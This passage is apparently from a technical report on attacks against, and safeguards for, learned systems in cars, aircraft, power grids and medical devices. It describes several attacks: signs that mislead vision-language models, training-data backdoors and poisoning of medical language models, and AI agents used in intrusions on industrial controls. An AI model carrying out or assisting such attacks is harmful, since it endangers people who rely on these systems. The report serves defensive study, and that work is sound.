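Wang and colleagues suggest that memory is part of the explanation. Three of the four cars stored a sign once they had detected it for a second or more, and still acted on it a minute after the team had hidden it. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect it. If there are ten such moments and they are independent, an attack with a 90 per cent chance of hiding the sign at each one has only a 35 per cent chance of succeeding overall (0.9¹⁰). Making a car detect a sign that isn't there is easier, because one false detection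 is enough. Even a 10 per cent chance at each of the ten moments gives a 65 per cent chance overall. When the team allowed for memory, the success rates of some published hiding attacks fell from between 50 and 90 per cent to 6.6 per cent or less.

But memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without it also resisted every attack, and the car that missed the stop sign had it.

### Lasers and written commands

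Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses, so laser light from another source can interfere with it. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle at High Speed and Long Distance* (2025), Takami Sato, Ryo Suzuki and colleagues made an obstacle disappear from the lidar data of a car travelling at 60 km/h. The attack succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time until the car was 20 metres away, the distance it needed to brake. It also worked on newer lidars that mark their pulses to recognise them. A camera or radar could still detect the obstacle, but this helps only if the software slows the car when its sensors give conflicting readings.

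Some newer vehicles and robots use vision-language models, which are networks trained on images and text that can describe a scene and plan what to do in it. Luis Burbano, Alvaro Cardenas and colleagues found in *CHAI* (2025) that these models may treat writing in the scene as an instruction. Signs worded to exploit this misled a driving model in about 82 per cent of trials and a drone looking for a place to land in about 68 per cent. The team also misled a small robotic car in the real world.

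This weakness may be harder to remove than the one the stickers exploited. A driving model has to follow road signs, so it cannot ignore all text and must learn which text to follow.

One defence is to check a robot's plan before the robot moves. Zachary Ravichandran and colleagues reported in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) that such a check cut the share of unsafe plans that robots carried out under attack from 92 per cent to less than 2.5 per cent. The attackers in their tests gave the robot malicious instructions. An attack on the sensors, however, would deprive the check of the accurate information it needs about the robot's surroundings.

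### False positions and phantom aircraft

Interference with aircraft sensors is already routine. Jamming drowns out satellite-navigation signals, while spoofing replaces them with false ones that give an aircraft the wrong position. OPSGROUP, an association of flight crews and operators, estimated that spoofing affected about 1,500 flights a day in August 2024, up from 300 in January. Most spoofing occurs near conflict zones, where the likely targets are drones and missiles.

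The false position also affects other equipment, such as the system that warns pilots of high ground. This system compares the aircraft's position with a terrain map, so spoofing can make it order a climb when there is no high ground below. Pilots who have heard several false warnings may hesitate when a real one comes. A learned component that matches camera images of the ground to a map could help, since it does not need satellites.

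Collision-avoidance equipment also depends on radio signals. On 1 March 2025, several crews approaching Washington's Reagan National Airport received alerts about aircraft that did not exist. Senator Ted Cruz later said that the US Navy and Secret Service had caused the alerts by testing counter-drone equipment in the same frequency band. Giacomo Longo, Martin Strohmeier and colleagues had already produced such aircraft deliberately in a laboratory, in *On a Collision Course* (2024). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) judged in January 2025 that attackers were unlikely to manage this outside a laboratory. It added that upgrading to ACAS X would fix one of the two weaknesses the researchers had found, but that the other had no remedy yet.

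The networks that researchers verified for ACAS Xu would offer no protection against a phantom aircraft. The proofs assume that the intruder's reported position is correct or nearly so, and a network that responds perfectly to a phantom can turn its own aircraft towards a real one.

### Meter readings that agree with each other

Power-grid operators check their sensors against each other. Suppose one line brings 100 megawatts into a substation and two others carry 60 and 40 out. If an attacker changes the 40-megawatt reading to 50, the outflow exceeds the inflow by 10 megawatts, and the operator's software flags an error. But if the attacker also changes the 100-megawatt reading to 110, the readings balance and the software accepts them as correct.

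On a whole grid, this check is part of state estimation, which uses the model

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

Here *z* is the list of meter readings, *x* is the unknown state of the grid, *H* is a table of numbers that relates *x* to *z*, and *e* is measurement noise. The software finds the state *x̂* that best fits the readings and raises an alarm if the size of the mismatch, *z* − *Hx̂*, exceeds a threshold.

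In *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2009), Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter proved that some false readings leave this mismatch unchanged. If an attacker adds *Hc* to the readings, for any list of numbers *c*, the best estimate moves from *x̂* to *x̂* + *c*. The new mismatch is

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

which is the same as before. In the substation, *c* is the imaginary 10 megawatts on the second outgoing line. The check looks for readings that contradict the physical model, and these do not.

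The attacker needs to know *H* and control several meters at once, which usually means breaking into the grid's network first. The proof also uses a linear approximation of the grid, and the full equations can reveal a crude attack. Rakesh Bobba and colleagues showed in 2010 that operators can prevent undetectable attacks in the linear model by protecting a well-chosen set of meters, as many as there are unknowns. Protecting two of the substation's three meters would be enough, since a change to the third alone would show up. A large grid has thousands of unknowns, so this becomes expensive.

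Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to recognise false readings from patterns in past data. These detectors do well against attacks like those in their training data, but much worse when the attacker adapts. Jiangnan Li, Yingyuan Yang and colleagues showed this in *ConAML* (2021) on simulated power and water systems, using false readings that obeyed the physical constraints and misled the detector. They later found that defences borrowed from image recognition had inherent limits when applied to these detectors. Adding random padding to the detector's input made the attacks much less effective with little loss of accuracy, but this has been shown only in simulation and against the attacks the defence's designers tried.

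### Altered scans and poisoned training data

In *CT-GAN* (2019), Yisroel Mirsky, Tom Mahler and colleagues used a neural network to add fake tumours to lung scans and remove real ones. Three radiologists who did not know about the tampering diagnosed cancer in 99 per cent of the scans with added tumours and declared the patient healthy in 94 per cent of those with tumours removed. Once told, they were still deceived by 60 per cent of the additions and 87 per cent of the removals. A screening program also classified the added tumours as real, so having a doctor check the program's answer is little help when both examine the same altered scan.

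The scanner could prevent this by digitally signing each image when it takes it. The signature would reveal any later change to the file, without anyone having to recognise a fake tumour.

Tampering with training data can be harder to notice. In *BadNets* (2017), Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg added a hidden rule to a sign-recognition network by putting altered examples in its training data. It classified ordinary signs as well as a network trained on unaltered data, but classified a stop sign with a particular sticker as a speed-limit sign. Even a large test on ordinary images would not reveal the rule.

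Medical language models have a similar weakness. Daniel Alber and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 that replacing 0.001 per cent of a model's training text with medical misinformation made harmful answers more likely, while the model's scores on standard medical tests did not fall. They could filter out most of the harmful answers by checking the model's output against a database of established medical facts. Carmakers and device makers have more control over their data than language model builders, who collect text from the open internet, but many start from a network that someone else has trained.

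### The attacks on Ukraine and Poland

The attacks that have disrupted power grids used much older methods. On 23 December 2015, intruders took over the control software of three Ukrainian distribution companies and opened circuit breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. Staff restored power by going to substations and closing the breakers by hand. A year later, malware written for grid equipment blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. According to the security company Mandiant, another attack caused an outage in October 2022, which coincided with Russian missile strikes.

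Attackers targeted Poland's energy sector on 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, they hit more than 30 wind and solar farms and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers. They damaged controllers at the farms, so grid operators could no longer monitor or control the sites remotely, but the farms kept generating. At the heating plant, the attackers tried to erase the company's data, but the company's detection software blocked the attempt.

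CERT Polska found that remote logins at the farms required no second proof of identity and that many devices still had their factory passwords. Companies in the industry also often reuse passwords at several sites, so separate wind farms can share a weakness, as cars running the same software do. The intruders had enough access to interrupt generation, but analyses indicated that losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid that day.

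CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed an attack on a second, smaller heating plant that serves 50,000 residents. The attackers got in through an error in the setup of a private mobile network and shut down a steam turbine, but operators responded quickly enough to keep the heat on. CERT Polska found the same error at other Polish organisations.

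Investigators disagree about who carried out the attack, though the same defences would have helped in either case. The Hacker News (2026) reported that CERT Polska blamed a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security firms ESET and Dragos attributed the attack, with moderate confidence, to a different group.

### Intrusions run by AI

AI is now making ordinary intrusions faster. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) describes tools in which language models carry out stages of an attack. By November 2026 the agency had responded to many incidents involving such tools, some at critical infrastructure organisations. It found that the tools let attackers try more targets and more routes in less time, but the attackers used the same methods and looked for the same weaknesses as before.

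Laboratory tests suggest that the tools can also reach physical equipment. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reported that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios run by the consultancy Booz Allen in an isolated laboratory. The models got from the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. The security firm Frenos tested only whether models could plan an attack. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reported that three of the ten models Frenos tried produced a complete attack plan in about 90 per cent of attempts. The best foreign model that anyone can download did so in 36.2 per cent. Frenos did not name the models, which makes its figures hard to check.

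Kovacs (2026), in *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars*, reported that researchers at the security firm Forescout used Claude to adapt a known attack from one industrial controller to another. The work took hours and cost hundreds of dollars, and it ended by disabling the device. An attacker who wanted to control the equipment would have failed, but the attackers in Poland set out to disable controllers.

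The other case was a real intrusion at a Mexican water utility between December 2025 and February 2026, in which an unknown attacker used models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* presents it as an early example of commercial AI helping someone find industrial controls. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* adds that Claude identified a system near the controls as important without the attacker pointing it out. The attacker tried to reach the controls but failed.

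### Equipment that waits years for a patch

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. Dragos' *Refuted by Default* describes how the company, which makes security software for industrial networks, searched its own code with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In three days, one search of 63 code repositories produced 2,094 possible flaws. Other AI agents, told to disprove each finding, rejected about 79 per cent. The search also combined flaws into ten possible attack routes, five of which worked completely on a test system. The company fixed the flaws it identified. It argues that defenders have the advantage because they have the source code and can test on real installations.

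The software's maker has this advantage, but a fix doesn't protect equipment until the owner installs it. If a substation controller receives updates only during maintenance every three years, a flaw discovered at a random time stays open for 18 months on average. With two discoveries a year, the controller has an average of three known, unpatched flaws, and with ten a year it has 15. Faster discovery therefore makes this controller less safe unless its owner also patches it more often or makes it harder to reach.

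Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects many more flaws to be discovered. It told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* quotes the agency's advice to replace equipment too old to receive updates or get it back into support. *AI Attacks on OT*, by the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber, argues that industrial operators can never patch as fast as attackers move and should take their equipment off the public internet instead. It cites a count of 134,000 industrial control systems that anyone online can reach.

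In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration approved a software update for about 465,000 Abbott pacemakers to fix a flaw that could have let a nearby attacker change the device's settings. Patients had to visit a clinic to get the update. In 2019 Medtronic recalled insulin pumps with security flaws that it could not fix with an update, and offered replacements. The agency knew of no patient harmed by an attack in either case.

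US law has since required part of this work to be done before a device is sold. Since March 2023, makers of new connected devices have had to submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, show that they can supply updates, and list the device's software components. The list helps when a flaw appears in a component that many devices share. These duties do not cover older devices already in hospitals or in patients.

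### Limits on AI in control networks

The main official advice on learned components in such equipment is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which nine agencies from seven countries published on 3 December 2025. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and run physical equipment. The agencies advise owners to understand the risks of AI, consider whether they need it, set up oversight and testing, and build in ways for it to fail safely.

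CISA and its partners give their most specific advice about the connection between the AI and the controls. They recommend sending data out of the control network to the AI system without giving that system permanent access back in, so that an intruder who takes over a forecasting model cannot use it to reach a circuit breaker. They also say that owners should be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation, and that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

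One-way data flow suits a component that gives forecasts or maintenance advice. It is less useful for one that has to act within a second, because that component needs a route to the controls and a person may be too slow to approve each action. It also does not protect against false meter readings, which travel in the permitted direction. The guidance recommends comparing the AI's results with other sensors, which would help if the attacker had not altered those as well.

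### Adversarial examples or ordinary break-ins

Some security researchers think that adversarial examples have received too much attention. Justin Gilmer and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Giovanni Apruzzese, Hyrum Anderson and colleagues argued in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022) that attackers in practice often get past learned defences with simple tricks, without the calculations in research papers. Industry experience fits this view. The security training organisation SANS describes extended outages that attackers caused by disabling login systems and servers, without any malware written for industrial controls.

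However, that record may understate the danger from adversarial examples. Few learned components control grid equipment directly, so attackers have had little reason to target them. A break-in also leaves traces in computer logs, whereas a sticker attack looks like an ordinary perception error once somebody has removed the sticker. A false sign or written command might also make a car brake on an empty motorway, which an attacker could not do by knocking over a stop sign.

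For power grids and medical devices, ordinary break-ins are clearly a greater danger at present than attacks on AI, and better passwords would have protected the Polish wind farms more than a more robust neural network. In aviation, the most frequent problem is false radio signals, which mislead conventional receivers as well as those that use machine learning. It is less certain which danger is greater for driverless cars. They act on sensor data with nobody at the wheel, but tests on commercial cars suggest that an attack designed on one network is unreliable against another. A sticker also affects only the cars that pass it, while an intruder in the company's update system could reach the whole fleet.

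Protecting ordinary computers also prevents some attacks on learned components, because an attacker usually has to break into a network before altering a hospital's scans or a grid's meter readings. Attacks that use stickers, lasers or false satellite signals don't require a break-in, so defences against them have to be in the vehicle or aircraft itself.

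## Trials of automatic safeguards that act during operation

Developers can't formally verify most large neural networks or test them for long enough to rule out rare failures. Many engineers therefore leave the learned controller unverified and concentrate on a simpler mechanism that can overrule it, an approach called runtime assurance.

In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out that the proof of such a safeguard holds whatever the main controller does. If that controller is a neural network, developers can retrain it without redoing the proof, whereas its test results lose much of their value after every update. Hobbs and colleagues still want some separate grounds for trusting the main controller, which the safeguard would supplement.

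### When the backup must take over

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. It combines an advanced controller, a trusted backup controller and a rule for switching between them. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule in its basic form:

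1. Predict the system's state one time step ahead if it carries out the advanced controller's command.
2. If that state is safe, pass the command on unchanged.
3. Otherwise, use the backup's command.

A state counts as safe only if the backup can keep the system within its safety limits from then on. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

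Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards an obstacle, and the backup applies the brakes. They take 0.5 seconds to respond and then slow the car by 6 metres per second every second. The car needs

20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 6) = 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 metres

to stop, so the backup has to take over about 43 metres before the obstacle. If it takes over at 40 metres, the car hits the obstacle at about 23 km/h. The rule looks one step ahead because the car keeps moving between checks. With ten checks a second it covers 2 metres from one to the next, so the switch may have to come at 45 metres.

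Engineers can work out the safe states of a simple system in advance. In a complex system, the computer can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre repeatedly during operation, although long predictions are sensitive to noise. With simulation, nobody needs to prove that the backup always finds a safe path, because if it fails to find a new one, the system follows the last path that passed the check.

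The standards organisation ASTM International based its F3269 standard for uncrewed aircraft on Simplex. According to Hobbs and colleagues, F3269 was ASTM's first standard for runtime assurance in such aircraft, and its second version also allows other kinds of safeguard.

### Braking gradually

A Simplex car would drive at full speed until it was 43 metres from the obstacle and then brake as hard as it could. It might also switch rapidly between its two controllers near the limit, which wears out equipment and alarms passengers. A control barrier function avoids the sudden switch by restricting the main controller more and more as the car approaches the limit.

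The designer defines a safety margin *h*(*x*), which is positive in safe states and zero at the limit. The safeguard then permits only actions for which

rate of change of *h* ≥ −α*h*

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. When the margin is large, it may shrink quickly. When it reaches zero, it may not shrink at all. If the condition always holds, a margin that starts at *h*₀ is still at least *h*₀e^(−α*t*) after *t* seconds, so it never becomes negative.

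For the car, let *d* be the distance to the obstacle, *v* the speed and *a* the acceleration, and reserve a fixed 10 metres for the brake delay. The margin is *h* = *d* − 10 − *v*²/12, and it changes at the rate −*v* − *va*/6. With α = 0.5 per second and a speed of 20 metres per second, the condition gives these limits:

| Distance to obstacle | Margin *h* | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
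| 103 m | 60 m | 3 m/s² |
| 83 m | 40 m | 0 (the car may hold its speed) |
| 63 m | 20 m | −3 m/s² (moderate braking) |
| 43 m | 0 m | −6 m/s² (full braking) |

The safeguard passes the main controller's command unchanged if it is within the limit, and otherwise substitutes the closest allowed command. The gentler intervention starts earlier, at 83 metres instead of 43. Raising α to 2 delays it to 53 metres but makes the braking more abrupt. Either way, the guarantee depends on the car being able to brake at 6 metres per second squared when the margin runs out, which it can't do on ice.

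*Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an overview of the theory, includes experiments with car safety systems and robots. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses how safety filters based on these functions can leave a system stuck at an unwanted resting point or in a loop, even if the main controller alone would always have reached its target. For example, a robot whose destination lies behind a wall may stop at the wall permanently, because the filter prevents the collision but does not plan a route around the wall.

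### Fighter jets that pull up by themselves

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in service on F-16 fighters since late 2014, has the longest field record. It follows the Simplex pattern, although it supervises a human pilot rather than a neural network. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began to recover immediately, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

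In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio from another jet. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The latest count credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system (AGCAS) with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli subsidiary gave these figures when announcing that Israel would fit the system to its own F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The U.S. Air Force had already credited the system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s in 2022, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025).

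The F-22 cases are disputed. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* reported that Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, counted only one of the three as a save. In one of the others, the software sounded an alarm and the pilot pulled up unaided. The F-16 saves are more convincing because an aircraft diving with an unconscious pilot would almost certainly have crashed.

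A count of saves leaves out the crashes the system failed to prevent. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground, and states that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these. The 98 per cent figure is a developer's estimate, not a measured fall in deaths. The US Navy evidently finds the case persuasive, since the trade magazine Aviation Week reports that the Navy will begin fitting the system to two more types of jet.

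Auto GCAS's designers required the system first to do no harm, then not to interfere, and only then to prevent collisions. They worried that pilots would turn it off if it took over needlessly. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The designers concluded from the results that the system should activate less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a recovery could still clear the ground, because an alert pilot would already have acted by then.

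This calls for a late and forceful manoeuvre. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) likewise requires the recovery to use the strongest command allowed and pass exactly at the edge of the forbidden zone. A barrier function with a low α instead acts early and gently, which is pleasant for passengers but would annoy a pilot who wants to fly low.

### Learned pilots on the X-62A

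The Air Force has also flown learned controllers with automatic limits in its X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight controls. According to The Air Current, a system from the 1990s monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot.

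Trimble, in *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A*, reported that algorithms from four companies flew the X-62A for more than 17 hours in December 2022. ADBR reported that the first flights revealed some differences from simulation but no major problems. In 2023, machine-learning agents fought mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16, with the aircraft coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reported that the programme made 21 test flights and that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights.

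Twenty-one flights without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 13 per cent per flight, by the calculation behind the 3/*p* rule. The safety pilots' record also doesn't show how often the automatic trips cut in. The trips more clearly helped to speed up testing. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software in under a year, and the school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, told The Air Current that every flight counted as low risk because the trips stayed the same.

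Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a test of a barrier function on the same aircraft in September 2024. Their safeguard mixes the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre, a level turn away from danger:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup

The weight λ is near 0 when the aircraft is far from a limit and rises to 1 at the limit. Over five flights, a pilot tried to exceed limits on altitude, position and g-force. The aircraft passed all 14 tests and never crossed an altitude limit or the virtual fence, but it exceeded the g-limits by fractions of a g. The safeguard used a simplified model of the controls and treated the aircraft as a single point in still air.

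The intervention was also less smooth in practice than in theory. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down as λ rose and fell. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bobbing by giving the backup more weight, but they wanted to leave the pilot some control.

A human flew the aircraft in these tests, so they didn't show how the safeguard performs when a machine-learning system is flying. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested this in simulation, with a neural network flying a detailed model of the X-62A towards another aircraft. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analysed the hazards of testing it in real flight. The proposed flight would keep the safety trips and a safety pilot as further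 layers of protection behind the barrier function.

### Safe distances between cars

In 2017, the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed a similar safeguard for cars, called responsibility-sensitive safety. It checks each action the planning software proposes against five rules: keep a safe distance, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on the right of way, take care where the view is blocked, and avoid a crash if possible without causing another.

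The first rule has an exact form. If one car follows another, the gap must be at least

*v*ᵣρ + *a*ρ²/2 + (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*) − *v*ₓ²/(2*B*)

Here *v*ᵣ and *v*ₓ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to *a* during that time, and then brakes at *b* or harder. The front car brakes at no more than *B*. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b* = 6 and *B* = 8 metres per second squared, the gap must be at least 22 metres.

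This is shorter than the 43 metres for a fixed obstacle because the front car also needs room to stop. The gap depends heavily on the assumed braking. If the designers assume that the front car never brakes harder than 6, the gap falls to under 14 metres, and a front car with better brakes could cause a crash. If they allow for a rear car that manages only 4 on a slippery patch, the gap grows to 40 metres, and other drivers will keep cutting in. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Philip Koopman, Beth Osyk and Jack Weast, 2019) makes this point and extends the formula to slopes and bends.

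Mobileye worked through 37 kinds of pre-crash situation from a US government list to show how the rules apply to each. This checks how much the rules cover but doesn't measure a crash rate. A car that obeys the rules should never be to blame for a crash, but another driver can still hit it. Like every safeguard of this kind, the rules also rely on correct information about where other road users are, so if the cameras miss a pedestrian, the rules won't make the car keep its distance from them.

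### Insulin doses and power lines

Automated insulin systems limit the dose regardless of what the control algorithm calculates. Suppose a patient's glucose is 8 millimoles per litre, each unit of insulin lowers it by 3, and one unit from an earlier dose has yet to act. That unit will lower glucose to 5. If the safeguard must keep glucose from falling below 4, it can allow at most another third of a unit, even if the algorithm calculates a whole one.

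The systems also need a fallback for when the glucose sensor fails, and two designs have one that does not depend on the algorithm. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G gives insulin at a fixed, cautious rate for up to 90 minutes and then returns to the pump's ordinary programme. OpenAPS, a design developed by patients, sets each adjusted rate for only 30 minutes. If the controller crashes or loses its connection, the adjustment expires and the pump returns to its usual rate without any further command.

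Power grids have used automatic safeguards for over a century. A protection relay measures the current in a line and opens a circuit breaker if the current stays too high, and it works the same way whether a person or a neural network controls the grid. On one standard international curve, at the basic time setting, the relay trips after about ten seconds if the current is twice the relay's threshold, and after about three seconds if it is ten times the threshold.

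However, a relay protects equipment, and disconnecting a line can worsen problems elsewhere on the grid. In the North American blackout of August 2003, a relay in Ohio opened a heavily loaded line that had no short circuit, and the failure then spread rapidly. Researchers therefore want to stop bad commands before they overload anything. Bingqing Chen, Priya Donti and colleagues did this in 2021 by adding a final layer to a neural network that controls solar inverters. The layer uses a simplified physical model of the grid to find the closest command that keeps every voltage within its limits. In simulations of a 37-bus network, the controller never broke those limits, and it learned to waste little solar power. As with the barrier functions, the guarantee depends on how accurate the model is.

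### Inputs unlike the training data

These safeguards act when a system nears a limit that engineers have specified. A detector of unfamiliar inputs is supposed to warn earlier, when a learned component receives an input unlike its training data. Common methods flag an input if the network assigns low confidence to its answer, or if its internal activations are far from those produced by the training examples.

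Yucen Lily Li and colleagues argued in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that both methods measure the wrong thing. A network that has learned only to tell cats from dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a cat, because it looks only for features that separate the two animals. It may also be unsure about an ordinary animal that looks a bit like both.

Results in one field may not carry over to another either. In *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), Max Gutbrod and colleagues compared 24 detection methods on medical images and found that success on everyday photographs did not predict success on medical ones, so a hospital can't rely on a general ranking to choose a method.

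False alarms are a further obstacle. Researchers often compare detectors at a setting that accepts 95 per cent of familiar inputs. With a camera that takes ten images a second, that setting would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. Requiring several alarms in a row would help but would also delay the response to something new. Joris Guérin and colleagues argued in 2023 that unfamiliarity is the wrong thing to detect, since a network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one.

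The latest X-62A work monitors behaviour instead. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) describes an agent that learned to evade missiles in billions of simulated missions, and new algorithms that assess how closely its performance in the air matches the simulation. Such a monitor could detect a problem even if no single input looked unusual, but only after the agent's behaviour had begun to change.

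### Bad sensors, false alarms and nowhere to stop

A safeguard that acts on faulty sensor data can be more dangerous than no safeguard, as the Boeing 737 MAX accidents showed. In the insulin example, a sensor that reads 12 instead of 8 would raise the permitted dose from a third of a unit to one and two-thirds units, which is enough to kill the patient. Designers therefore add checks on the safeguard's inputs. Auto GCAS, for example, checks for missing signals and implausible values, and doesn't take over if a system it relies on has failed.

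Turning off the safeguard when a sensor fails works for a fighter because there is normally a conscious pilot to fall back on, but a driverless car can't do this. Auto GCAS also has an easier task, since terrain is fixed and mapped, while a car has to find pedestrians with cameras and radar, often using a neural network. To guard against perception failures, Mobileye builds two perception systems, one with only cameras and the other with radar and lidar. This helps to the extent that the two fail at different times. Plausibility checks are also weak against an attacker, who can choose a false position that looks reasonable.

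False alarms lead people to stop using the protection. One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots turn Auto GCAS off. Its designers delayed the intervention and gave pilots an off switch and a second mode with smaller safety buffers for low flying. Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch increased pilots' trust. The right balance between preventing harm and avoiding false alarms varies. Hobbs and colleagues note that a lift door should reopen whenever someone might be in the way, because a false alarm delays the lift by only a few seconds.

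The hardest objection is that some systems have no safe state. A car can usually stop, although stopping on a motorway or a level crossing is dangerous. An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, and a grid operator can't disconnect everything. An insulin pump can stop delivery but can't remove insulin it has already given, and a patient with type 1 diabetes who goes without insulin for many hours may become seriously ill. The usual reply is that the backup only needs to keep the system safe until something better is available. For instance, an aeroplane can circle in clear airspace as long as it has fuel and somebody can eventually land it.

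Two dangers can also call for different manoeuvres. The F3269 design allows several backups, such as one to avoid the ground and one to avoid forbidden airspace. Engineers can check each backup separately, but the switching rule then has to select between them. One experimental system deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, and may enter forbidden airspace to avoid a hill. A single backup that handles the two dangers together might find a path that avoids both, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that it takes much more time and money to develop.

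## Experiments with human supervisors

When an automatic safeguard cannot resolve a problem, designers usually rely on a person to take over, such as the safety pilot in the X-62A or the driver of a self-steering car. They assume that this person will notice the machine's mistake, understand it and act in time. Researchers have tested this assumption by deliberately making machines fail and recording what people do.

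The ways human supervision can fail depend on the supervisor's role. Some supervisors approve every action before it happens, and they may accept bad advice. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes an assistant that suggests actions to a grid operator in under three seconds and changes nothing until the operator confirms one. Other supervisors watch a machine that acts by itself and step in if it goes wrong, as drivers do with Tesla's Autopilot, but they may stop paying attention. Robotaxi companies employ remote assistants who wait until a car requests help, so they can help only if the car detects that it has a problem.

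### How quickly drivers take over

Takeover time is the time from a warning or visible danger until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button to take control. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The slowest drivers had a 60-second countdown, so part of the range reflects how much time drivers were given rather than how fast they could take over.

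| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | 1.19 seconds longer |
| Doing a hands-free visual task | 0.29 seconds longer |
| Having more time before the danger | 1.35 seconds longer |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second shorter |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual warning alone | 1.41 seconds shorter |

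The results for closed eyes and for sound or vibration come from five or fewer studies each.

At 120 km/h, a car covers 91 metres in 2.72 seconds. Many drivers need longer than the average, and a driver who touches the brake may not have understood the situation. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and found recommended warning times of 5 to 15 seconds. In the experiments they compared, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to take over, and the recommended warning left them another 6 seconds. To give that much warning at 120 km/h, the car would have to recognise the problem 288 metres away. If the warning comes even earlier, drivers may take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

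Nearly all these times come from simulators, since only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Most of the studies also had participants take over more than once, which makes them faster. Liang and colleagues also cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, which took an average of 1.14 seconds. But the people in those cars were test drivers whose job was to expect a failure, so an owner who has gone months without one will probably be slower.

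### Why better automation can make supervision worse

A car can warn its driver only if it detects that it is about to fail. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) studies silent failures, in which a partly automated car steers towards a neighbouring vehicle without alerting the driver. The driver can prevent the crash only if they are already paying attention.

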